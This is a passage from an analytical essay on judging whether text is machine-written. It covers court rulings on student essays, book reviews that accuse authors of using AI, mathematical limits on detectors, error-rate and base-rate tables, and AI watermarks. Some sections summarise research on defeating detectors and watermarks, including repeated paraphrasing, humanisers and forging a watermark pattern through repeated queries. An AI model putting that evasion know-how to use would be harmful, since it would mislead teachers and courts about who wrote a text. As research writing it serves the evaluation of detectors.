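Other evidence in the case was stronger. According to the professor, chatbots at the time could use sources only up to about September 2021. The mistakes and loose structure were concentrated in passages with examples from 2023, while a passage with an example from 2019 was polished. A student writing unaided would have no obvious reason to write worse about recent events. The essay also repeatedly spelled out abbreviations it had already introduced, which the examiners took as a sign of several separate chatbot requests. The applicant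 answered that his bachelor's thesis had also been criticized for inconsistent abbreviations.

He had also taken a three-year degree taught entirely in English and got the highest possible score in the writing section of the GMAT, a standardised admissions test. The judges replied that good English could not explain why the quality varied so much, and that he had submitted no earlier versions of the file and no record of his research.

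In both cases the court said that the decision rested on the examiners' reading and the software's result was only a reason to look more closely, so it did not decide how reliable the software was. In the second case it also dismissed the applicant's own test with another detector, which had found nothing suspicious. The judges noted that EU data protection law, which restricts purely automated decisions, also made a human check advisable.

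But the examiners' verdicts closely followed the software's. The professor told the court that 10 to 15% of essays scored above 30%, and that the examiners had judged the software probably right in nearly all of these cases. Below 30%, they usually did not find enough evidence to reject anyone. The software and the examiners may both have been very accurate, or the scores may have influenced what the examiners found. Nobody had checked their verdicts against essays of known origin. Verdicts from an examiner who did not know the scores would have been much better evidence.

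Both rulings were provisional. Each applicant asked for a place before the main case was decided, so he had to show that he was very likely to win it. In the presentation *Trust in Co-Creation*, Heckmann and Rachut (2024), two legal scholars at the same university, call it a myth that the 2023 ruling created legal certainty.

### Newby v. Adelphi University

In November 2024 Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York State, submitted a history essay he had worked on with a tutor from the university's support programme for autistic students. Turnitin scored the essay as 100% AI-generated, and his professor, Micah Oelze, gave it a zero and reported him. Newsday reports that Oelze also thought it lacked "the voice that I associate with Orion (or any college student)".

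Oelze wrote in his report that Newby denied using AI to write the essay but admitted using Grammarly. Newby disputed the admission, saying that a tutor had helped him with grammar. Even an undisputed admission would have been ambiguous, because Grammarly both corrects and generates text. Newby's family ran the essay through two detectors, including Grammarly's own, and both classified it as human-written.

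The university's academic integrity officer found Newby responsible, ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop, and then rejected his appeal against the officer's own decision. Newby sued, and in January 2026 he won. Marber (2026), in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, gives several reasons:

- After the finding, Oelze had emailed Newby to say that he had expected the integrity office to reach its own decision. He advised Newby to repeat that AI had not written the essay. The judge held that this at least undermined the accusation.
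- The university's code of conduct required a finding to rest on a preponderance of the relevant information, meaning that the violation had to be more likely than not. The officer had not considered the two contrary detector results.
- The code entitled Newby to an adviser of his choice, which he did not get.
- The same officer had decided the case and the appeal, so the right to appeal was meaningless.

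The email may mean that Oelze had changed his mind about the essay, or he may simply have been telling Newby what to write so that somebody would review the case. The judge did not ask him. Newby had brought an Article 78 proceeding, which allows a New York court to review whether an institution acted arbitrarily or broke its own rules, according to LCW's *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record For Student* (2026). The court was not asked to decide who wrote the essay, and the judge did not do so.

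The judge also did not decide whether Turnitin is reliable. She faulted the university for ignoring the other two results, so a committee that had considered them, noted that free detectors often miss machine text, and still found against Newby might have satisfied her on that point. Newby's lawyer told CBS News that the opinion was "groundbreaking", but other judges don't have to follow it because New York's Supreme Court, despite its name, is a trial court.

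### A revision history as evidence

In *Harris v. Adams* (2024), the parents of a Massachusetts high school student asked a federal court to order his school to raise his grade and remove a cheating penalty from his record. Turnitin had flagged part of a history project. The teacher then checked the document's revision history, which showed that the student had spent about 52 minutes on it, while most of his classmates had spent seven to nine hours. The project also cited books that did not exist. The judge declined to intervene while the case continued, because the school had good grounds for concluding that he had cheated.

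This evidence is much stronger than the evidence in the other disputes. A student might write quickly, or draft in another program and paste the text in, but few students who write unaided would do either and also cite nonexistent books. The evidence doesn't depend on the student's style, so it would be just as informative if the model had imitated that style perfectly.

The revision history helped the school in Massachusetts, and the lack of one counted against the applicant in Munich. A student who expects suspicion therefore has a reason to keep drafts. But a student who slowly retypes a chatbot's essay, with a few corrections, would also have a long revision history, and many honest people never save earlier versions. Missing drafts are weak evidence unless the writer knew that somebody might ask for them.

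### A prize-winning story

Public accusations follow no agreed procedure. In May 2026 a contender for the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, an international competition, faced accusations of using AI. *Granta*, which had published the story, asked Claude to judge it. The author was cleared and later won the prize.

Desai and colleagues mention the case only in passing and do not report what Claude answered or why the author was cleared. The author may have proved the story was their own, perhaps with drafts, or it may be that nobody could prove otherwise. Claude's answer would have been weak evidence either way, since models from early 2026 made mistakes about wording in about one case in six on the study's 860 documents.

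Stanley Druckenmiller's admission immediately settled the question about the wording of his newspaper column that summer, but no such admission ended the prize dispute.

### Accusations in Amazon reviews

Some book reviewers accuse a book of being machine-written without being asked. For *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Victor Dibia collected 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers in early 2026. A language model identified 38 that seemed to make this accusation, and 36 of them did on closer reading. The table shows the main reason each reviewer gave.

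| Main reason | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Style of the prose | 8 |
| Shallow or generic content | 7 |
| No reason given | 7 |
| Bad writing or editing | 4 |
| Visible AI output, such as generated images | 4 |
| The author may not exist | 3 |
| Factual errors | 2 |
| Unlike the author's other work | 1 |

Only seven reviews cited evidence that another reader could check without judging the quality of the writing, namely the visible output or doubts about whether the author existed. Reviewers also took bad grammar as a sign of a machine, while the Munich examiners took perfect English as one, and if both count, almost any essay can look suspicious.

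Readers' suspicions also varied with a book's subject. Among reviews that strongly complained of shallow content, 13.0% of those for books about AI also blamed AI, compared with 4.4% of those for books on gardening, self-help and American history. Books about AI may be machine-written more often, but their readers are also already thinking about chatbots and may be quicker to blame one for a disappointing book.

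Two accusations were certainly wrong, because they concerned books from 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. They allow a rough estimate of how often readers wrongly accuse human authors. Dibia's figures imply that 223 of the reviews were of books published before 2023, so 2 of 223, or 0.9%, made a false accusation. For newer books, 34 of 640 reviews, or 5.3%, made an accusation. If the rate of false accusations was the same for newer books, about 6 of those 34 would be false.

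The true number is probably higher, because some reviews of the older books were written before ChatGPT existed, and other readers may have noticed the publication date and so not suspected a machine. An estimate based on two reviews is also very uncertain, but it is useful because accusations against books that cannot be machine-written are among the few that anyone can check.

Dibia considers an accusation stronger when several reviewers make it about the same book and at least one points to something concrete. Eight books drew two or more accusations, and four of them met both conditions. The most accused book was *The ChatGPT Millionaire*, a self-published guide to making money with the chatbot. Nine of the 18 critical reviews that Dibia collected for it alleged machine writing, yet the book averaged 4.1 stars from 4,603 ratings and reviews. Dibia makes no claim about who wrote any of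 the books. Reviewers can read one another's reviews before posting, so the nine accusations can't be treated as independent.

The accusations had no visible effect on sales rank. Books with at least one accusation had a median position of 5.5 on their bestseller lists, compared with 7.0 for the others. The comparison covers only bestsellers, so it cannot show whether suspicion kept other books off the lists.

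### Who had to prove what

The result of a dispute often depended more on who had the burden of proof than on the strength of the evidence. Khan wanted the court to rely on his brother's reference, so the judge's doubts were enough to reduce its value. To punish Newby, the university had to show under its own rules that a violation was more likely than not. The Munich court also placed the burden on the university, but prima facie proof shifted much of it to the applicants, who then had to explain why their essays looked as they did, even if their only honest explanation was hard work.

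Judging the style alone was enough only where the decision-maker was free to give the text little weight. The Munich examiners also compared the text with other texts. No judge in these cases ruled on whether a detector was reliable. Such a ruling was unnecessary in Munich because of the human reading, and in New York because of the university's procedural failings.

The New York judge was reviewing how the university had reached its decision, and faulted it for ignoring the student's own detector results. In Munich, such results made no difference, because the court was deciding for itself whether the applicant was entitled to a place and did not rely on detectors. Either ruling could easily mislead a student about what would help in another country, or even at another university.

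### The disputes that stay unreported

In most of these disputes nobody established who wrote the text, so the rulings can't be used to measure how often judges or examiners are right. A court that upholds a penalty has found only that the evidence met a legal standard, and Newby's victory doesn't show that the professor was wrong about the essay.

Reported cases are also a small and unusual sample. Newby's mother told Newsday that the family had spent a six-figure sum on legal costs. The penalty was a workshop, but they feared that a second accusation could lead to expulsion. Few families could afford this, and a student who has used a model has less reason to go to court. In England and Wales, most students who dispute a university's final decision go to an independent complaints body, which publishes anonymised summaries of only some cases.

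The Munich court saw only a few cases, but it estimated that the examiners had considered possible AI use in about 150 to 180 other essays. Some of those applicants presumably knew that the examiners were right. Others may have been wrongly rejected and decided that a lawsuit was not worth the trouble, but the published rulings do not show how many.

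## How much weight a verdict of machine authorship can bear

People who decide disputes like these usually have to act on a probability that the text is machine-written. In theory, the overlap between human and machine writing limits how high that probability can be. In practice, it also depends on the judge's error rates and on how common machine text is.

### The overlap between human and machine writing

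Suppose only three essays on a topic are possible. Students write them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and a model writes them 20%, 30% and 50% of the time. Total variation distance, or TV, measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are:

TV = ½ × Σ |P(text, if human) − P(text, if machine)|

The sum runs over all possible texts. Here the differences are 0.3, 0 and 0.3, so TV is 0.3. It would be 0 if students and the model were equally likely to write any given essay, and 1 if no essay could come from both.

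A detector in effect chooses which of the possible texts to call machine-written. If it flags only the third essay, it catches 50% of machine texts and wrongly flags 20% of human ones, a gap of 0.3. No other choice gives a larger gap. With any number of texts, the gap is largest when the detector flags exactly the texts that a model is more likely to write, and it then equals TV. So for every detector,

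true positive rate ≤ false positive rate + TV

If TV is 0.2, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 21% of machine texts.

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this into a limit on AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random machine text a higher score than a random human one. AUROC equals the average true positive rate over all false positive rates from 0 to 1. The true positive rate can be at most the false positive rate plus TV, and never more than 1. Averaging that ceiling gives

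AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of human and machine text is 0.2, even the best possible detector has an AUROC of at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing. To catch 90% of machine texts while wrongly flagging 1% of human ones, a detector needs a TV of at least 0.89.

The theorem does not give the size of TV. Sadasivan and colleagues argued that it would shrink as models improved, and estimated that it did so across four sizes of GPT-2. Those were base models, but post-training has since given assistants a style that detectors recognise far more easily, so a better model's writing is not necessarily closer to human writing.

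Measured error rates also provide a minimum for TV, because the gap between a detector's true-positive and false-positive rates can't exceed it. On the texts that Kalashnikova and colleagues used, two detectors were right 88% of the time, a gap of 0.76. Ordinary readers were right 59% of the time, a gap of only 0.18, so they missed most of the available evidence. When models imitated particular authors in Epoch AI's test, Pangram's gap was still about 0.89, though it was only about 0.5 for Gemini's imitations of scientific writing. The theorem therefore gives little reason to dismiss today's detectors on texts of several hundred words, but more reason to expect detection to get harder if someone trains a model specifically to write like people.

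### When more text helps

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that the limit applies to one sample of text, and that small differences add up over many. Unless human and machine writing are exactly alike, a detector with enough independent samples can become as accurate as anyone wants. The number of samples needed grows as 1/TV², so halving the difference quadruples the text needed. In one of their experiments, giving a simple classifier two texts from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97.

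The reply works well for a social media account or a website with hundreds of posts, but less well for one essay, where the only samples are its sentences. A person who writes one formal sentence will probably write another, so the second adds less evidence than the first. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their result to dependent sentences, but it then requires more text. Sadasivan and colleagues objected that a teacher can't ask a student to write several essays for one assignment. However, a teacher could follow Rivera Soto and colleagues' advice and judge several of a student's essays together.

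Editing can also remove the difference that the reply depends on. According to *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026), replacing enough of a machine text can make it match a human source exactly, and then no amount of text helps a detector. If a model never gives any token more than twice the probability that the most similar human writer would, replacing a random half of the tokens with suitable alternatives is enough. Few students could calculate those alternatives, but a program trained to evade detection might come close. Even without editing, some passages of machine text resemble human writing, and *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts* (2026) proves that such passages increase the amount of text a detector needs.

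### From error rates to probabilities

The probability that an accusation is right can be calculated from the base rate and the judge's likelihood ratio, which comes from the judge's two error rates. A judge who made no false accusations in a test would have an infinite ratio, so the calculation should use an upper limit for the false positive rate instead of zero. A judge who wrongly accuses 2% of human texts in the long run would get 150 of them all right only about 5% of the time, so a perfect score on 150 human texts gives an upper limit of about 2%. In general, when a judge makes no false accusations, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of human texts.

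The last three columns show the chance that a text is machine-written after a verdict of "machine", for three base rates.

| Judge and texts | Machine texts caught | Human texts flagged | Likelihood ratio | 1% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary readers, ten genres | 59% | 41% | 1.4 | 1.4% | 14% | 59% |
| One experienced reader, journalism | 87% | 5.6% | 15 | 13% | 63% | 94% |
| Majority of five experienced readers, journalism | 99.3% | 0 of 150, so up to 2% | at least 50 | 34% | 85% | 98% |
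| Pangram, imitated style | 90% | 0 of 495, so up to 0.6% | at least 150 | 60% | 94% | 99% |
| The same, counting each human author once | 90% | 0 of 99, so up to 3% | at least 30 | 23% | 77% | 97% |
| Pangram, text entirely by a model | 96.7% | 0 of 9,687, so up to 0.03% | at least 3,000 | 97% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |

The row for ordinary readers assumes that they were equally accurate on human and machine texts. If one essay in ten is machine-written, about six of every seven students these readers accused would be innocent.

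The panel's and Pangram's results are minimums, and they depend heavily on how many human texts the researchers tested. The panel may be much better than 50, but 150 articles are too few to show it. Counting Epoch AI's 99 human authors instead of their 495 passages lowers Pangram's minimum on imitated text to 30. The last row uses the large test by Desai and colleagues, whose human texts also include several by the same writer, so 3,000 is probably too high for a guaranteed minimum.

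If 1% of texts are machine-written, a detector with a likelihood ratio of 150 would still be wrong in about two out of five accusations. A prize jury that expects almost every entrant to be honest faces this problem.

### What a verdict of "human" is worth

The value of a "human" verdict depends instead on how much machine text the detector misses. The next table shows the chance that a text Pangram called human is machine-written, given the miss rates from Epoch AI's test and the same three base rates.

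| Machine texts | Missed | 1% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All imitated passages | 10% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 9% |
| Imitated scientific writing | 25% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 20% |
| Gemini imitating scientific writing | 48% | 0.5% | 5.1% | 32% |

A miss rate of 10% makes a "human" verdict fairly strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 10 in the writer's favour. At 48%, a rough figure from only 33 passages, the ratio is about 2, so the verdict only halves the odds that a machine wrote the text. For text that has gone through a good humaniser, the verdict can be worthless. Pangram caught only 1.5% of the humanised abstracts in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, so it would call them human almost as often as it does real human writing.

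The probabilities in the first two columns are low mostly because of the base rate. An editor who sees only "human" verdicts may conclude that the detector is keeping machine text out, when there may have been little machine text to begin with or the detector may be missing most of it.

### How common is machine text?

Real base rates span the whole range in these tables. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable web pages contained machine-written or machine-edited text in August 2026. The share grew by an average of 8.1 percentage points a year from January 2025, up from 4.6 in the two years before.

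The researchers could not simply count the pages that their detector flagged, since even pages from before language models produce some flags. The usual correction is

base rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (true positive rate − false positive rate)

If a detector catches 90% of machine texts, wrongly flags 2% of human ones and flags 10% of a collection, the estimated share of machine texts in that collection is (0.10 − 0.02) ÷ (0.90 − 0.02), or about 9%. If it flags only 2% of the collection, the estimate is zero, and every flag is probably a mistake. A school could apply the same correction to its own flags, provided the error rates were measured on similar writing.

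Estimates for scientific papers vary far more. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) concludes that around 10% of papers published in 2024 showed signs of language model use. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) puts the share in biomedicine at 89% by the end of 2025. The two estimates differ in year, field and method, and the second is higher than previous estimates. Both also count assistance, which can include correcting an author's English.

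At a base rate of 89%, someone who labelled randomly chosen papers machine-assisted would be right 89% of the time. An accusation of machine assistance could then be very likely true without showing much about the author's conduct. The share of papers that a model wrote from scratch could be far smaller, and an editor who wants to accuse an author of that needs the smaller figure. School essays have no single base rate, because it changes with the assignment, the rules and the students' age.

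### A different population of writers

The probabilities hold only if the disputed text comes from writers like those in the test. *Style as a Confound* ran several detectors on academic papers by non-native writers from 2018 to 2022. Some detectors flagged fewer than 1% of the papers and others nearly all of them. If a school quoted Pangram's likelihood ratio but used one of the worst detectors, the actual ratio would be about 1.

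Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, argues that some false accusations are inevitable because some students naturally write almost as a model does. If a share of students is within a distance d of the model's writing, measured as TV, then for any detector

average false positive rate ≥ share × (true positive rate − d)

If 10% of students write within 0.05 of the model and a detector catches 80% of machine texts, it would falsely flag at least 0.1 × (0.80 − 0.05) = 7.5% of honest essays, or about 750 people in a university of 10,000 students.

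The inequality is correct, but Garland chose the 10% and the 0.05 for illustration, partly because detectors from early 2023 made so many mistakes on essays by non-native speakers. In the study by Desai and colleagues, Pangram caught 96.7% of machine texts and wrongly flagged at most about 0.03% of human ones. By the same inequality, at most about 3 in 10,000 of those human texts came from writers within 0.05 of the models. Students at a particular university could be closer to the models than those writers were, and a model told to write like a student would also be closer to the students. But current evidence gives no reason to assume 10%.

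A school can also change the error rate by changing what counts as a flag. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero on admissions essays written before ChatGPT and found a very low false positive rate when only the label "AI" counted. The rate rose about tenfold when "mixed" labels and lower-confidence results also counted. A tenfold rise would reduce a likelihood ratio of 150 to 15. If one essay in ten is machine-written, the probability that a flagged essay is machine-written would then fall from 94% to about 63%.

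### Choosing whom to test

Teachers often run a detector only on essays that already look suspicious. This raises the base rate among the tested essays if the teacher's suspicions are better than chance, but it can raise the false positive rate. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 10 of 1,000 human essays, and all 10 are among the 100 most formal. A teacher who tests only those 100 gets a false positive rate of 10% instead of 1%. If the detector catches 90% of machine essays, its likelihood ratio falls from 90 to 9.

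Testing everyone avoids that problem but produces more false flags in total. Washington State University cancelled its detector contract in February 2026, according to Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026). The software had checked nearly 150,000 assignments in one term, and a university memo estimated that almost 1,500 flags were probably wrong, assuming a 1% false positive rate. At the 0.03% rate in the last row of the first table, there would be about 45 false flags. The university's decision was reasonable if its detector's false positive rate really was near 1%, but the memo only assumed that rate.

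Repeated tests cause a similar problem. Someone who runs a human-written essay through five detectors, each with an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging it, has about a 5% chance of getting at least one false flag.

### Mixed authorship

The first table compares text that a person wrote unaided with text that a model wrote, but many essays are neither. Suppose that in a class of 100, a model wrote 10 essays, 40 students wrote their own and had a model correct the grammar, and 50 students worked unaided. At the rates that Rajendhran and colleagues measured, Pangram would flag all 10 model-written essays, about 22 of the 40 corrected essays and probably none of the unaided ones. Only 10 of the about 32 flagged essays, or 31%, would be model-written, even if the detector flagged no unaided work.

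Whether the other 22 did anything wrong depends on the school's rules. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) divides an accusation into three steps. The accuser sees that a text resembles machine writing and infers that a model produced it, then that this student used the model, and then that the student broke a rule. The detector's error rates apply to the first two steps at most. No single label describes how the paper itself was written. By Schnell's account, GPT-5.6 Pro proposed structures and drafted passages, and he then rewrote most sections and checked the mathematics.

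### Judges who rely on the same tells

If five experienced readers and Pangram both call an article machine-written, their likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if their errors are independent. The combined ratio, 50 × 150 = 7,500, would then raise a 1% base rate to about 99%. But if the readers and the software both react to the same vocabulary, the readers' verdict may add almost nothing, and the probability would stay near the 60% that Pangram's verdict gives alone.

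A little evidence suggests that detectors and human readers make different mistakes. Russell and colleagues found that the version of Pangram available at the time wrongly flagged three of the 150 human-written articles their panel read, while the panel's majority flagged none. Three articles are too few to estimate how often both would be wrong together. A second detector of the same type, or a second teacher in the same department, is more likely to share the first one's mistakes.

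### Drafts, exams and conversations

Evidence about how someone produced a text avoids many of these problems. Revision histories can be strong evidence, as in the Massachusetts case, though people can fake or lose them. Schnell adds that notes and signed records of the writing process can be incomplete. A valid digital signature proves that nobody has altered the record, but not that the record is true. There seem to be no measured error rates for teachers who interpret revision histories, so the first table cannot include this evidence.

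A school can also compare homework with supervised work. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) cites a large sample from before modern AI assistants in which the same students' supervised and unsupervised scores were only moderately related, so a student who does much worse under supervision has not necessarily cheated. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) cites pre-ChatGPT research on paid ghostwriting, which found that even invigilated exams are not a complete safeguard.

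Asking the student about the essay has a theoretical advantage over running a detector, because a detector can use only what the text contains, while a teacher can choose each question after hearing the last answer. In Schnell's terms, the questions change the experiment, and a good questioner picks those that a student who wrote the essay and one who did not would answer most differently. A teacher might ask where a quotation came from, or how the argument would change if one assumption were false.

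Talking to a student about an essay shows whether they understand it, which is only indirect evidence of who wrote it. A student who studied a chatbot's essay carefully could answer well, and a nervous student who wrote every word could answer badly. Conversations also favour people who speak fluently. They work best where the school mainly wants to know whether the student has learned the material.

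### Watermarks and stored output

A watermark would change the theoretical limit, because it deliberately makes machine text different from human text. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the method. A model often has several equally suitable next words, and normally a random number settles the choice. With a watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words settle it instead. Readers notice no difference, but anyone with the key can check whether the words match the choices the key would produce. A person who writes formally should be no more likely than anyone else to match the key by chance, so a watermark avoids the biggest weakness of detectors that judge style.

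EU law has made watermarks much more common. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, providers have had to mark AI-generated content since 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December. Anthropic announced in August that it would watermark future Claude models worldwide and add the watermark to older ones. OpenAI extended its marking to text in the EU, according to an October update to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026).

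For someone judging an essay, Anthropic's own list of limits is important:

- The key recognises only Claude's text, so a missing watermark does not show that a person wrote it.
- Short texts, factual passages and code contain few free choices and so carry little of the signal.
- A complete rewrite removes the watermark, though light editing probably does not.
- The watermark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited.
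- It contains nothing that identifies a user or a conversation.

A translation by Claude also carries the watermark, because Claude chooses every word of it. If a student wrote an essay in Spanish and had Claude translate it, the submitted text would be watermarked even though every idea was the student's. Proofreading usually leaves too few of Claude's words for the watermark to be detected, so a watermark may be fairer than Pangram for essays that a student wrote and a model corrected.

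People can attack watermarks too. In 2023 Sadasivan and colleagues tested an earlier type, which makes a model favour certain words. Five rounds of paraphrasing cut the detection rate from above 99% to below 20%. They also queried a small model a million times and learned enough of the watermark's pattern to forge it, writing texts themselves that the detector almost always rated as more likely to be watermarked than the model's own. Claude uses a different method, so these figures do not apply to it, but a court would want to know whether anyone had tried to forge the newer type.

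AI companies could also store everything their models write and search it for a disputed text. Sadasivan and colleagues found that such a system caught almost all machine text even after one paraphrase, but only about 60% after five. The system also made it easy to frame a student. A teacher could ask the model to paraphrase the student's genuine essay, the company would store the paraphrase, and a search for the original would then find a match. A match would be convincing only if the stored text was older than the student's essay. The companies would also have to keep and search millions of private conversations. A student can more easily offer their own chat history, though it leaves out anything they did on another account.

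### Matching the evidence to the decision

The probability a decision requires depends on the harm of a mistake. If a school considers one false punishment as bad as 19 undetected cheats, it should punish only when the probability exceeds 19 ÷ 20, or 95%. The likelihood ratio it needs is then

required ratio = required odds ÷ prior odds

| Probability required | Base rate 1% | Base rate 10% | Base rate 50% |
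|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99 | 9 | 1 |
| 95% | 1,881 | 171 | 19 |
| 99% | 9,801 | 891 | 99 |

A conversation with the student needs the least evidence, because it can clear them as well as incriminate them. A flag from a well-tested detector is enough, provided the teacher asks how the student wrote the essay instead of making them refute a score. An ordinary reader's impression is too weak even for this if the student would feel accused. A teacher could avoid the problem by asking every student, or a random few, to explain their work.

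Lowering a grade or recording misconduct requires more than a verdict of machine authorship. At a base rate of 10%, a likelihood ratio above 9 makes machine authorship more likely than not, and the verdicts of the panel and of Pangram both exceed that. But as the class with 40 grammar-corrected essays shows, the school also needs evidence that separates a forbidden use of AI from a permitted one, such as invented sources or a revision history in which finished pages appear at once. Token Runner reports that a third of the AI cases that reached Washington State's hearing boards between 2023 and 2025 ended in "not responsible" because the detector was the only evidence.

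A school that wants to be 95% sure before expelling a student needs a likelihood ratio of 171 at a base rate of 10%. Pangram's minimum ratio on imitated text is slightly lower. Its minimum on text written entirely by a model is far higher, but it applies only if the school can rule out that the student merely had a model edit the essay, which the detector cannot do by itself. Even if the ratio just meets the 95% requirement, up to one in 20 expelled students would be innocent.

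Legal standards do not translate into fixed percentages, but an expert could testify, for example, that a verdict of machine authorship was at least 30 times more likely for a model's imitation than for a published author's own work. This could be a substantial part of the case in a dispute over a contract that forbids machine wording, but in a criminal trial over a threatening email, the main question would still be who sent it.
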